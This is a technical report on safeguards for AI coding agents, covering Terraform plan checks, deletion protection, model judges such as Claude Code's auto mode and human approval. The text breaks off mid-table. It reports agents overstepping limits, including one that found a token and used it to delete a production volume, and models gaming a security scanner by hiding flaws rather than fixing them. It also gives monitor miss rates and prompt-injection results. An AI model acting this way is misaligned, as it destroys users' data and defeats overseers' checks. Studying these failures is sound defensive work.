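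| Resource | In the edited files | In the state and the cloud | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging database | Missing | Exists | Delete |
| Production database | Encryption on | Exists, encryption off | Delete, then create |
| Web server | Unchanged | Matches the files | None |

The same command produces a different plan if any of these inputs changes. Grigorev's loss came from a swapped state file. The real resources can also change. If a colleague enlarged the web server through the cloud provider's website during an outage, the agent's next `terraform apply` would shrink it again, because Terraform plans to reverse such differences by default, as HashiCorp explains.

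A small edit can also affect more than the resource it touches. According to a HashiCorp support page, a planned change to one resource causes a planned change in any resource that refers to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who wanted passwordless login. The agent kept editing the Terraform files for the user pool, AWS's store of user accounts. The developer said that these edits had replaced the pool and destroyed user data, and that a later edit would have deleted it again.

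`terraform destroy` also computes a plan first, one that removes everything in the state, so a check on plans covers it without a separate rule. The guard should leave the first of the three steps switched on. Terraform can skip it for speed, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

### A rule that looks for deletions

Terraform normally prints the plan for people to read, but it can also save the plan to a file and convert it to JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. Shortened, the plan for the staging example looks like this:

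```json
{"resource_changes": [
  {"address": "aws_db_instance.staging",
   "change": {
     "actions": ["delete"],
     "before": {"tags": {"environment": "staging"}}}},
  {"address": "aws_db_instance.production",
   "change": {
     "actions": ["delete", "create"],
     "before": {"storage_encrypted": false,
                "tags": {"environment": "production"}},
     "after":  {"storage_encrypted": true,
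                "tags": {"environment": "production"}},
     "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]}}
]}
```

The `actions` list shows that Terraform will delete the staging database, and delete the production database before creating a new one. The last field names the setting that forces the replacement. Users can tell Terraform to create the new resource first, which reverses the order to "create", "delete". This shortens the outage but doesn't save the data, because the new database is still empty.

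HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* recommends searching the list for "delete", which finds all three cases and any combination that future versions add. A rule that protects production can therefore be short:

```
for each item in plan.resource_changes:
    if item.change.actions contains "delete"
       and item.change.before.tags.environment is "production":
        block the plan and report item.address
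```

The rule reads the tag from `before` because a resource that Terraform will delete has no `after`. This also means that changing the tag in the same plan cannot hide a deletion.

In the staging example, the first item passes and the second blocks the whole plan, including the deletion the developer wanted. The agent receives the address of the production database, so it can remove the encryption change and compute a new plan. That plan contains only the staging deletion, and the rule allows it.

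The rule depends on the tags, so it doesn't protect a production database that nobody tagged. A stricter rule blocks every deletion except of resources on a list, which here would contain only the staging database. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted. However, it would constantly interrupt a team that replaces its web servers with every release. A sensible compromise is to apply the stricter rule only to resources that hold data, such as databases, disks and file storage.

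The guard also needs a rule for plans it cannot interpret. HashiCorp tells programs to reject a plan in a major format version they don't support. A plan can also be marked incomplete, which means that at least one more round is expected. The guard then has to check the next plan as well.

### Policy engines

A policy engine is a program that evaluates rules like this one, separately from the tool whose actions they govern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a widely used one, Open Policy Agent (OPA). OPA takes JSON as input, evaluates it against policies written in the Rego language, and returns a decision to the program that called it. A team can pass a Terraform plan to OPA before applying it, because Terraform can export the plan as JSON.

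Sentinel is HashiCorp's own policy engine. In HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, it can check each run after the plan and before the changes. A team can make a policy advisory, which only produces a warning, or mandatory, with or without letting an authorised person override it. An advisory policy gives little protection against unattended agents, because nobody reads the warning in time. This matters most when auto-apply is on, which HashiCorp says applies a successful plan immediately.

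A policy engine blocks deletions only if someone has written a rule against them. *ARPaCCino* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes Rego rules from plain-language requests. Its sample rule allows only virtual machines with four processor cores. The rule reads the plan's `planned_values` section, which describes the resources as they will be after the change. A deleted database doesn't appear there, and a replaced one appears only in its new form, so a deletion rule has to read `resource_changes` instead.

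The agent must also be unable to bypass the policy engine. If production credentials are on the developer's laptop, the agent can run Terraform there without any policy check. A team can prevent this by giving those credentials only to the automated pipeline that runs the policy check.

### Studies of infrastructure code written by models

Several studies have run policy checks on infrastructure code written by language models, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well a deletion rule works. The studies still help show how models respond to policies.

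The closest study is *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026), which gave models 186 tasks such as setting up storage or a database on AWS. The code had to be valid, produce a plan and then pass an OPA policy that tested whether it built what the task described. GPT-5.4, working without documentation or retries, passed all three checks on 62.4% of the tasks. Its code reached the policy check on 144 tasks and failed it on 28 of them.

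An older model, GPT-4o, reached 84.4% when it could look up documentation and retry after errors. It still failed the policy on 14 tasks, but 11 of those passed once Jouini put the policy's text in the prompt. The policy in those 11 typically required a particular resource name that the task didn't mention. This is a reason for a guard to tell the agent which rule it broke. Doing so may help less with deletion rules, since an agent can often guess why a team wants to keep its production database.

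Passing a check doesn't always mean that the code meets the purpose of the check. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, asked three models to repair security flaws that the scanner Checkov had found in Terraform files. Each model's 96 repairs went through a series of tests. For the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results were:

| Test | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Checkov no longer reports the original flaw | 83.3% |
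| Checkov reports no flaw at all | 10.4% |
| Terraform can compute a plan | 39.6% |

Only 14 of this model's 68 repairs to real-world files got far enough to compare the plans before and after. Human reviewers judged that 10 of the 14 had removed the warning but left the flaw. In some repairs across the study, for example, a permission still covered every resource, but the model had restructured the file so that Checkov no longer flagged it. With only 14 cases, the exact share is uncertain, but the other two models had similar problems.

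An agent might also try to get around a deletion rule by changing a resource's tag instead of dropping the deletion. Teams can guard against this by requiring a person to approve any plan that removes a production tag.

The choice of rules also greatly changes the results. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) collected 3,570 pieces of Terraform code from seven models. When the prompts spelled out the security requirements in detail, 92.5% of the valid code from Claude Opus 4 passed the scanner Trivy, but only 23.1% passed Checkov. This is partly because code fails Checkov if it breaks a single rule. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) found the same effect in AWS templates. The templates satisfied 75.3% of the individual policies, but only 8.4% of templates satisfied all of them.

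These results don't carry over to deletions, because the tests mostly involve new infrastructure with nothing to delete. Alsaid and colleagues, for example, computed their plans with made-up credentials and never contacted a cloud provider. A test of deletion rules would need existing resources and realistic edits, some of which force replacements. It would mainly need to measure the false-positive rate, because a rule that searches for "delete" finds every deletion in the plan but may also block many that the team wants.

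### Terraform's prevent_destroy setting

Even without a policy engine, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy a resource whose entry in the files contains `prevent_destroy = true`. In the staging example, this setting on the production database would have stopped the apply with an error, because the plan replaces that database.

HashiCorp documents a large gap in `prevent_destroy`. Terraform reads the setting from the resource's entry in the files and doesn't record it in the state, so removing the entry also removes the protection, and Terraform plans an ordinary deletion. HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* adds that commenting out the entry has the same effect. The agent in the example deleted the staging database this way. If it had removed the production entry by mistake, `prevent_destroy` would not have stopped the deletion, but the policy rule would still have blocked the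 plan.

The `prevent_destroy` setting also accepts only a literal `true` or `false`, so it cannot depend on a variable. Many teams describe staging and production with the same files and use a variable to switch between them, so they have to protect both databases or neither. HashiCorp advises using the setting sparingly because it makes some changes impossible and stops `terraform destroy` from working.

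An agent that can edit the files can also change the setting to `false`. The setting therefore works best as a safeguard against unexpected replacements, when the agent edits something else without realising that Terraform will replace the resource as a result. To stop managing a resource without deleting it, an agent can use a separate Terraform option that removes the resource from the state and leaves the real one running.

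### Saved plans

Saving the plan closes most of the gap between check and use, in which `terraform apply` computes a new plan after someone has approved an earlier one:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan > plan.json
# the policy engine checks plan.json
terraform apply tfplan
```

The last command carries out the changes in the file. The file includes the configuration from the time of the plan, so later edits don't affect it. If the developer had approved a saved plan at 10:02, the colleague's encryption change at 10:05 would not have affected it, and Terraform would have deleted only the staging database.

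Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for a typed "yes". HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the plan file as approval, even if the plan deletes resources. The policy check or human review therefore has to happen before `terraform apply` runs.

Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since. A reply in kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform compares two values. The lineage identifies the series of state files, and the serial is a number that rises with each new version. If the plan was made from version 41 and another run has since created version 42, Terraform refuses to apply the plan.

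Applying a plan usually changes the state, so a plan file normally works only once. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user tried to display a plan while Terraform was applying it and got the "Saved plan is stale" error. The apply later failed, but the plan remained stale. After a partial failure, the agent therefore needs a new plan, which the guard must also check.

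The comparison covers only Terraform's own records. A saved plan carries out exactly the approved changes even if the real infrastructure has changed, which HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* presents as an advantage. This can be a disadvantage for deletions. If a colleague starts using the staging database for a customer demonstration five minutes after the approval, the state file stays the same, so the saved plan still deletes the database.

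A short time limit on saved plans reduces this risk, and a one-time authorisation token can tie an approval to one particular plan file. Plan files also need protection because, according to HashiCorp, they can contain passwords in readable form, even where Terraform hides them on the screen. A team that sends plans to a model judge should remove such values first.

### Previews in CloudFormation and Kubernetes

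CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure tool, offers a similar preview called a change set. It shows whether CloudFormation will add, modify or remove each resource, and whether a modification requires replacing the resource ("true", "false" or "conditional"). A cautious rule treats "conditional" as a deletion, because CloudFormation determines whether a replacement is needed only when it makes the change. Executing one change set invalidates the others for the same group of resources, much as applying a Terraform plan makes older plans stale.

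CloudFormation can also keep a resource it would otherwise delete, or take a final snapshot first, but removals and replacements have separate settings. A team that sets only the one for removals could still lose a database in a case like the staging example.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has weaker previews. The command `kubectl diff` compares a set of files with what is running, and a dry run sends a request to the server without saving the result. Neither produces a file that a later command must follow. A dry run can also understate a deletion. If an agent previews deleting a namespace (a named group of resources), the output shows only the namespace, although the real command would also delete everything inside it.

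### What a plan leaves out

A plan describes resources but not the data in them. Deleting an empty test database and deleting one with ten years of orders look the same in the plan, apart from names and settings. Some changes destroy data without any "delete" in the plan. For example, a new rule that removes stored files after one day appears as "create", and switching off a database's automatic backups appears as "update". A team that wants to catch these changes needs a separate check for each setting.

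Plans also leave out the effects of any scripts that Terraform runs while it creates or destroys a resource. Command filters have the same problem with scripts inside shell commands. Terraform's scripts appear in the JSON plan as part of the configuration, so the simplest rule is to block or review any plan that contains one.

Computing a plan can run code, because some Terraform files call an outside program to look up a value. A guard that runs `terraform plan` on an agent's files may therefore run a program that the agent wrote. Running the plan with read-only cloud credentials limits the damage such a program can do.

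People reviewing a plan can also miss changes made outside Terraform. Terraform detects these changes only in the resources it manages. According to IBM's support pages, newer versions print a note about an outside change only if it relates to something the plan would modify. The JSON version of the plan has a separate field for the changes Terraform detected, which a policy can check.

Most importantly, there is no plan to check if the agent doesn't use the tool. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume went straight to Railway, and the same agent could have called AWS directly too.

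### Protection on the provider's side

Protection at the provider also covers requests that an agent sends directly to it. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources from destruction by any means. The reply was that only a policy outside Terraform can do this, and that many cloud services have such an option for individual resources.

AWS's database service calls this option deletion protection. While it is on, AWS rejects any request to delete the database. In the staging example, Terraform would have tried to delete the production database, received an error and stopped before creating a replacement. Terraform doesn't undo the completed part of a failed apply, so it might already have deleted the staging database, but the developer wanted that deletion.

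An agent whose credentials can change the database's settings can usually switch the protection off. The protection still works well against mistakes, because an agent that misjudges an edit has no reason to switch it off first. Stopping an agent that works around refusals requires credentials that can't change the setting.

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's undo period for volumes, suits resources that a team sometimes deletes. AWS similarly waits at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key. The delay has no false positives, because the provider accepts every request and the owner can cancel it later. However, someone has to notice a mistake in time, so the provider should notify a person, not just reply to the agent.

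A provider-side check can also look at how a resource is being used. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a policy engine that checks an agent's requests to AWS before they are sent. In one scenario, an agent asked to shut down a server it thought was unused. The engine looked up the server's current connections, found that other systems depended on it and refused the request. The paper reports only simulated scenarios and gives no error rates, so it shows that the approach is possible but not how reliable it is.

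The table below compares these protections against four ways of losing a production database. The comparison applies when each protection is switched on and the database has the right tag.

| What happens | Policy rule on the plan | `prevent_destroy` | Deletion protection | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edit forces a replacement | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Restores the data |
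| The agent removes the database's entry from the files | Blocks it | Doesn't help | Blocks it | Restores the data |
| The agent calls the cloud interface directly | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Blocks it | Restores the data |
| A command empties the tables | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Restores the data |

Only a backup helps in the last case, which matches the Prisma loss, and it restores the data only up to the most recent copy.

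The backup has to be separate from the database, because providers may delete a database's automatic backups along with it, as happened to PocketOS and Grigorev. A copy in a second cloud account that the agent's credentials cannot reach survives both a wrong plan and a direct deletion request. Regular test restores are also worthwhile, since a team may otherwise find out that its backup doesn't work only after it has lost data.

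## Measurements of model judges and human approvers

Unlike a rule that searches a plan for deletions, a model judge receives the user's messages along with the proposed action, so it can try to identify which deletions the user asked for. Several groups have measured the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, but most of the figures come from Anthropic, its developer.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

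Many actions never reach the judge. Anthropic lets tools that only read files or search code run without this check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them through version control. The judge checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, still lets a command skip the judge, but auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any code run.

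The judge reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also withholds tool output because planted instructions usually arrive in it.

Because the judge does not see tool outputs, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the judge cannot tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the judge did worse on overeager actions when it also saw the agent's prose and tool outputs. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the judge some facts about the environment. For example, before a command such as `git reset --hard`, the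 judge now receives the repository's status, which shows whether there is uncommitted work.

Each review has up to two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the review ends. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material in a slower stage and reasons in writing before deciding whether to allow the action. Because the slow stage only covers actions that the fast stage flagged, it cannot catch one that the fast stage allowed.

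The default settings contain more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, or searching for credentials it can use
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work, for example by deploying to production

The PocketOS deletion seems to belong to at least two of these groups, because the agent searched for a token and then used it to destroy a volume.

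According to Anthropic's documentation, no user request can override a hard rule, and the built-in hard rule covers data leaks. Destructive actions come under soft rules. An exception in the settings can override a soft rule, and so can a user request that describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. A team can also list infrastructure that the agent may change only when the user names the change.

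After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, or ends the process if the run is unattended. If the judge returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, whereas most hooks allow it when they fail.

### Error rates that the makers report

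In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions.

| Stage | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's own employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The synthetic leaks were attempts to send out confidential data, many of them disguised.

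The slow stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

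Direct instructions influence the judge even more. *Ajar* (2026), which tested several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it once the instruction was in the user's own message. Anthropic largely designed it this way, since a direct order is the clearest form of consent. But the judge will probably do little to protect a user who asks for the wrong thing.

The 17% comes from very few cases. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If a company's agents attempted 20 such actions in a year, between two and six would get through. The rate for synthetic leaks is much more precise, at roughly 4% to 7%. (The fast stage's 6.6% does not match any whole number of misses out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Repeating runs doesn't add new cases.)

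Anthropic's 52 cases could include only dangerous actions that someone had noticed. If the unnoticed ones are subtler, the real miss rate is higher than the measured one.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the judge would block about 40 harmless calls in 10,000. If 10 of those 10,000 calls were dangerous, it would also block about 8 of them, so about one block in six would be correct. Anthropic can accept this because a mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once and does not interrupt anyone.

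OpenAI has published similar figures for the reviewer agent in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. 9,280 of them stayed within the sandbox, so the reviewer did not check them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

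The reviewer thus denied about 1% of the actions it saw, or 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic does not say how many of its 10,000 calls reached the judge, so its 0.4% isn't directly comparable with either number.

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Its results on prompt injection are more relevant to deletions. It missed only 0.7% of cases in which the planted instructions were meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8% when the remaining categories were included, among them destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues give no case numbers for these rates, so the uncertainty is unknown. They say that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to deny, and that their researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Even so, a reviewer that is lenient about deletions is a poor fit for someone mainly worried about losing data.

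Anthropic had two outside companies run attacks against auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with no permission checks at all, so the model's own resistance explains nearly all of this result. Codex's reviewer made a bigger difference, cutting the attacks' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

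### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode, and it gave a much worse result. The researchers wrote 128 requests for operations work, such as deleting old Git branches or cancelling jobs on a computing cluster. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things they could refer to and whether they involved a test or a production system.

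One request is "clean up my stale job for ticket 4812". A fixed rule uses the ticket number, the owner and the system to determine which jobs the request authorises the agent to clean up. Here that is only `job-dev-4812-a`, and the agent must not touch `job-dev-4812-s` or a job that the team shares. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in isolated containers with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something.

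| Task | Unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed | Authorised actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel cluster jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete Git branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Allowing for chance, the overall miss rate is between about 74% and 87%. Anthropic's 17% is far below that range, and the gap has three plausible explanations.

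Actions the judge never reviewed explain only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The simulation kept its records of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files such as `objects.json`. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the record instead. Without these edits, the judge missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70.3%.

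It is also doubtful how many of these edits would do harm outside the simulation, because editing a local list doesn't delete anything from a real cloud account. Ji and colleagues rightly note that an edit to infrastructure as code can lead to a deletion. But in the staging example, the deletion happens only when the agent runs `terraform apply`, which does go to the judge.

The definition of a miss also differs. Ji and colleagues count any permitted action that touches something outside the authorised list, so restarting the wrong test service counts as much as deleting production data. Anthropic's set contains only actions that a person objected to. Ji and colleagues also count each action separately, so one session with many wrong edits adds many misses.

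The choice of scenarios probably matters most. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side under similar names. The judge would often need the list of jobs that the agent printed to tell that a job belongs to somebody else, but Anthropic withholds tool output, including that list, from the judge. The judge also seems to react more to the size of an action than to its target. It often allowed a precise deletion of one wrong branch but was less likely to allow commands that deleted several at once.

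The two rates don't contradict each other because they come from different workloads, as Ji and colleagues point out, but those workloads overlap. Anthropic's examples of actions the judge should block include a mass deletion after "clean up old branches" and guessing which job to cancel after "cancel my job". The stress test includes both kinds of task, and auto mode allowed 34 of the 54 unauthorised actions in them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later benchmark that shares authors with the stress test, describes such underspecified instructions as common in operations work. A developer who often gives vague clean-up requests should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%.

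The 81% miss rate also has weaknesses. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with one agent model, on the April 2026 version of auto mode. Another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, and a person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%, but if the same share of all 253 labels were wrong, about 30 labels would be wrong and the rate could change more.

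The agent finished 38 of the 128 tasks safely without any guard and 42 with auto mode, a difference that chance could easily explain. The clearest gain was in restarting services, where auto mode stopped some unauthorised restarts in production but also blocked 13 authorised ones.

### Commands whose effects the judge cannot read

The October 2026 comparison by Wu and colleagues included six existing guards, one of which was auto mode. On the SABER tasks, 14.8% of auto mode runs ended in harm, the lowest share of the six. On the benchmark where a harmless-looking command starts a damaging tool, 62.7% did.

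In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to run `make migrate`, which should update a database. The project's version of that command also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed it, which was reasonable given the information available, because the user had named the exact command and its text contained nothing suspicious.

Wu and colleagues then kept Claude Code, the agent and the judge's underlying model, but replaced the built-in review with Caper, so that the judge saw each command's effects. The share of runs that ended in harm dropped to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks and to 10.0% on SABER.

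Showing Caper's judge the observed effects reduced both harm and the blocking of harmless tasks, which a stricter judge would not have achieved. When the judge received the whole conversation but no observed effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks that used the same command. With the effects, those figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. This fits Ray's result that the information a judge receives limits its accuracy.

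Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, neither of which is an Anthropic model. These runs therefore tested the design of auto mode more than the product customers use.

### How well people review prompts

A judge that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still be better than the person it replaces. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

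Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two blocked the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So an inattentive person adds little as a second check, especially on commands the model judge misses.

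Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so some of the decline could reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

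With more than a thousand testers, sampling error is small. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like developers at work. They were not working in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual.

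The judge's task in the study was also fairly easy. The commands were clearly dangerous, and because the study inserted them, the users had probably said nothing that looked like consent. Mistaking users' words for consent was the main cause of auto mode's misses in March. A routine-looking command that the user did ask for, such as `terraform apply`, would test both the judge and the people quite differently. The study gives no false-positive rates, and a reviewer who denied everything would have scored 100%.

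Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's March figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who denied every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

Other figures from Anthropic show more directly that people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, and by June 2026 almost half of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of staff had rules that let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox.

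Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

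### Which decisions to leave to the judge

Anthropic argues for making the judge the default because many developers approve almost everything or switch approval prompts off, while a judge doesn't tire. A judge also lets an agent work for hours without waiting for an answer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it early may already have been more productive.

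Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March and recommended using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans started in auto mode by default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that release 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

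The argument is convincing for routine work, especially for the quarter of sessions that would otherwise run with no checks. Even with the 81% miss rate from the stress test, using the judge is better than having no judge, provided that users don't take greater risks because they trust it.

It is weaker for rare actions that can do serious harm. If a company's agents attempt five unwanted deletions of a production database over several years, and the judge has an 11% chance of missing each one, as in the tester study, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. With a 17% miss rate, it is about 61%. A miss rate that is tolerable for force-pushing branches can be far too high for deleting a company's only customer database.

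Fixed rules suit these cases better. In Claude Code, a deny rule in the company's central settings takes effect before the judge, and neither a user's request nor a persuasive conversation can override it. The judge's own settings are weaker because a developer's exception can override a company's soft rule. A deny rule still has the weaknesses of text matching, so removing the permission from the agent's credentials is safer where the provider allows it. Both measures cause little disruption if agents never need to perform the action.

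Sometimes a team wants to take a high-risk action, such as retiring an old production database. An ask rule lets a person decide, even in auto mode. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest that the judge should ask for confirmation of high-risk actions rather than simply deny more of them. If such prompts come once a month, approval fatigue should matter much less.

Making prompts rarer won't be enough to make people good reviewers, however. The testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The content of the prompt may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. Some users must reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't prove that they notice more dangers in plans, but it does suggest that they read them.

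Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that a model judge is enough for the most serious actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the reviewer should complement good sandbox design and monitoring, not replace them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves. For a Terraform change, that means reading the plan as well as the command.

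## How a one-time authorisation token is built and what has been proved about it

Reading a plan protects the production database only if Terraform then carries out that plan and nothing else. A one-time authorisation token can enforce this. Its design draws on the idea of capabilities from operating systems and on a European rule for online payments.

### Origins in operating systems and payments

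*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, lost its billing records. Its compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler's permission let it overwrite the records.

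Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not keep them separate. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. Users would have had to pass the compiler a capability for their output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have sent output there.

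Like the compiler, a coding agent that runs with its user's cloud credentials has permissions that go beyond the request. In the staging example, the request concerns one database, but the credentials work for both. The PocketOS agent similarly used a token to delete a volume, though Crane had created the token for managing domains.

A capability can normally be used any number of times, but the payment rule ties a confirmation code to a single transaction. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK copy of the EU regulation, requires that the payer sees the amount and the payee and that the code is specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The original regulation on EUR-Lex (2018) gives the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as the reason for this requirement.

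For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees, but not how much each payee receives, so moving €50 from one listed payee to another changes nothing the code covers. A Terraform plan is also a batch, so an approval should cover every change in it, not a summary such as "one deletion".

### From a saved plan to an approval

Suppose the policy check has rejected the plan that replaces the production database. The agent removes the encryption change and saves a corrected plan at 10:00. It then sends the plan file to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the cloud credentials. The gateway keeps its own copy of the file and writes an intent record:

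```json
{"operation": "apply_terraform_plan",
 "account": "shop-cloud",
 "region": "eu-west-1",
 "plan_digest": "7c1e...",
 "delete": ["aws_db_instance.staging"],
 "create": [],
 "update": [],
 "preconditions": {"connections_to_staging": 0}}
```

The gateway takes the list of deletions from the plan itself, because an agent writing the record could leave one out by mistake. The record includes the account and region because databases in different accounts can have the same name. The precondition covers a change that Terraform's own check would miss, such as a colleague using the staging database for a customer demonstration.

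Next, the gateway puts the record in a standard form, because the same record written with a different field order or spacing would have a different digest. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes these details for JSON. Their design also makes values uniform where it can, for example by turning relative file paths into absolute ones.

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, claims to give identical representations to actions with the same meaning. This is possible for structured calls with a few known fields, but not for arbitrary scripts, because Rice's theorem implies that no program can always tell whether two scripts do the same thing.

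The gateway then checks the record against its policy before asking anyone to approve it, so approvers don't see actions it forbids. The policy might require that the plan deletes nothing in production and that this agent is allowed to propose changes to this account. An approval should not override these rules. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a call that a reviewer has approved must still pass the other policy checks.

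If the policy requires approval, the gateway computes the record's digest with SHA-256, a standard function for this purpose. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest. The gateway shows the developer that the plan deletes the staging database and changes nothing else. She reads this on her phone, which the agent cannot control, and approves it at 10:02. The gateway then issues the token.

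### The fields and the final check

The token contains or refers to six items:

| Item | In the example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Fingerprint of the intent record | Running a different plan |
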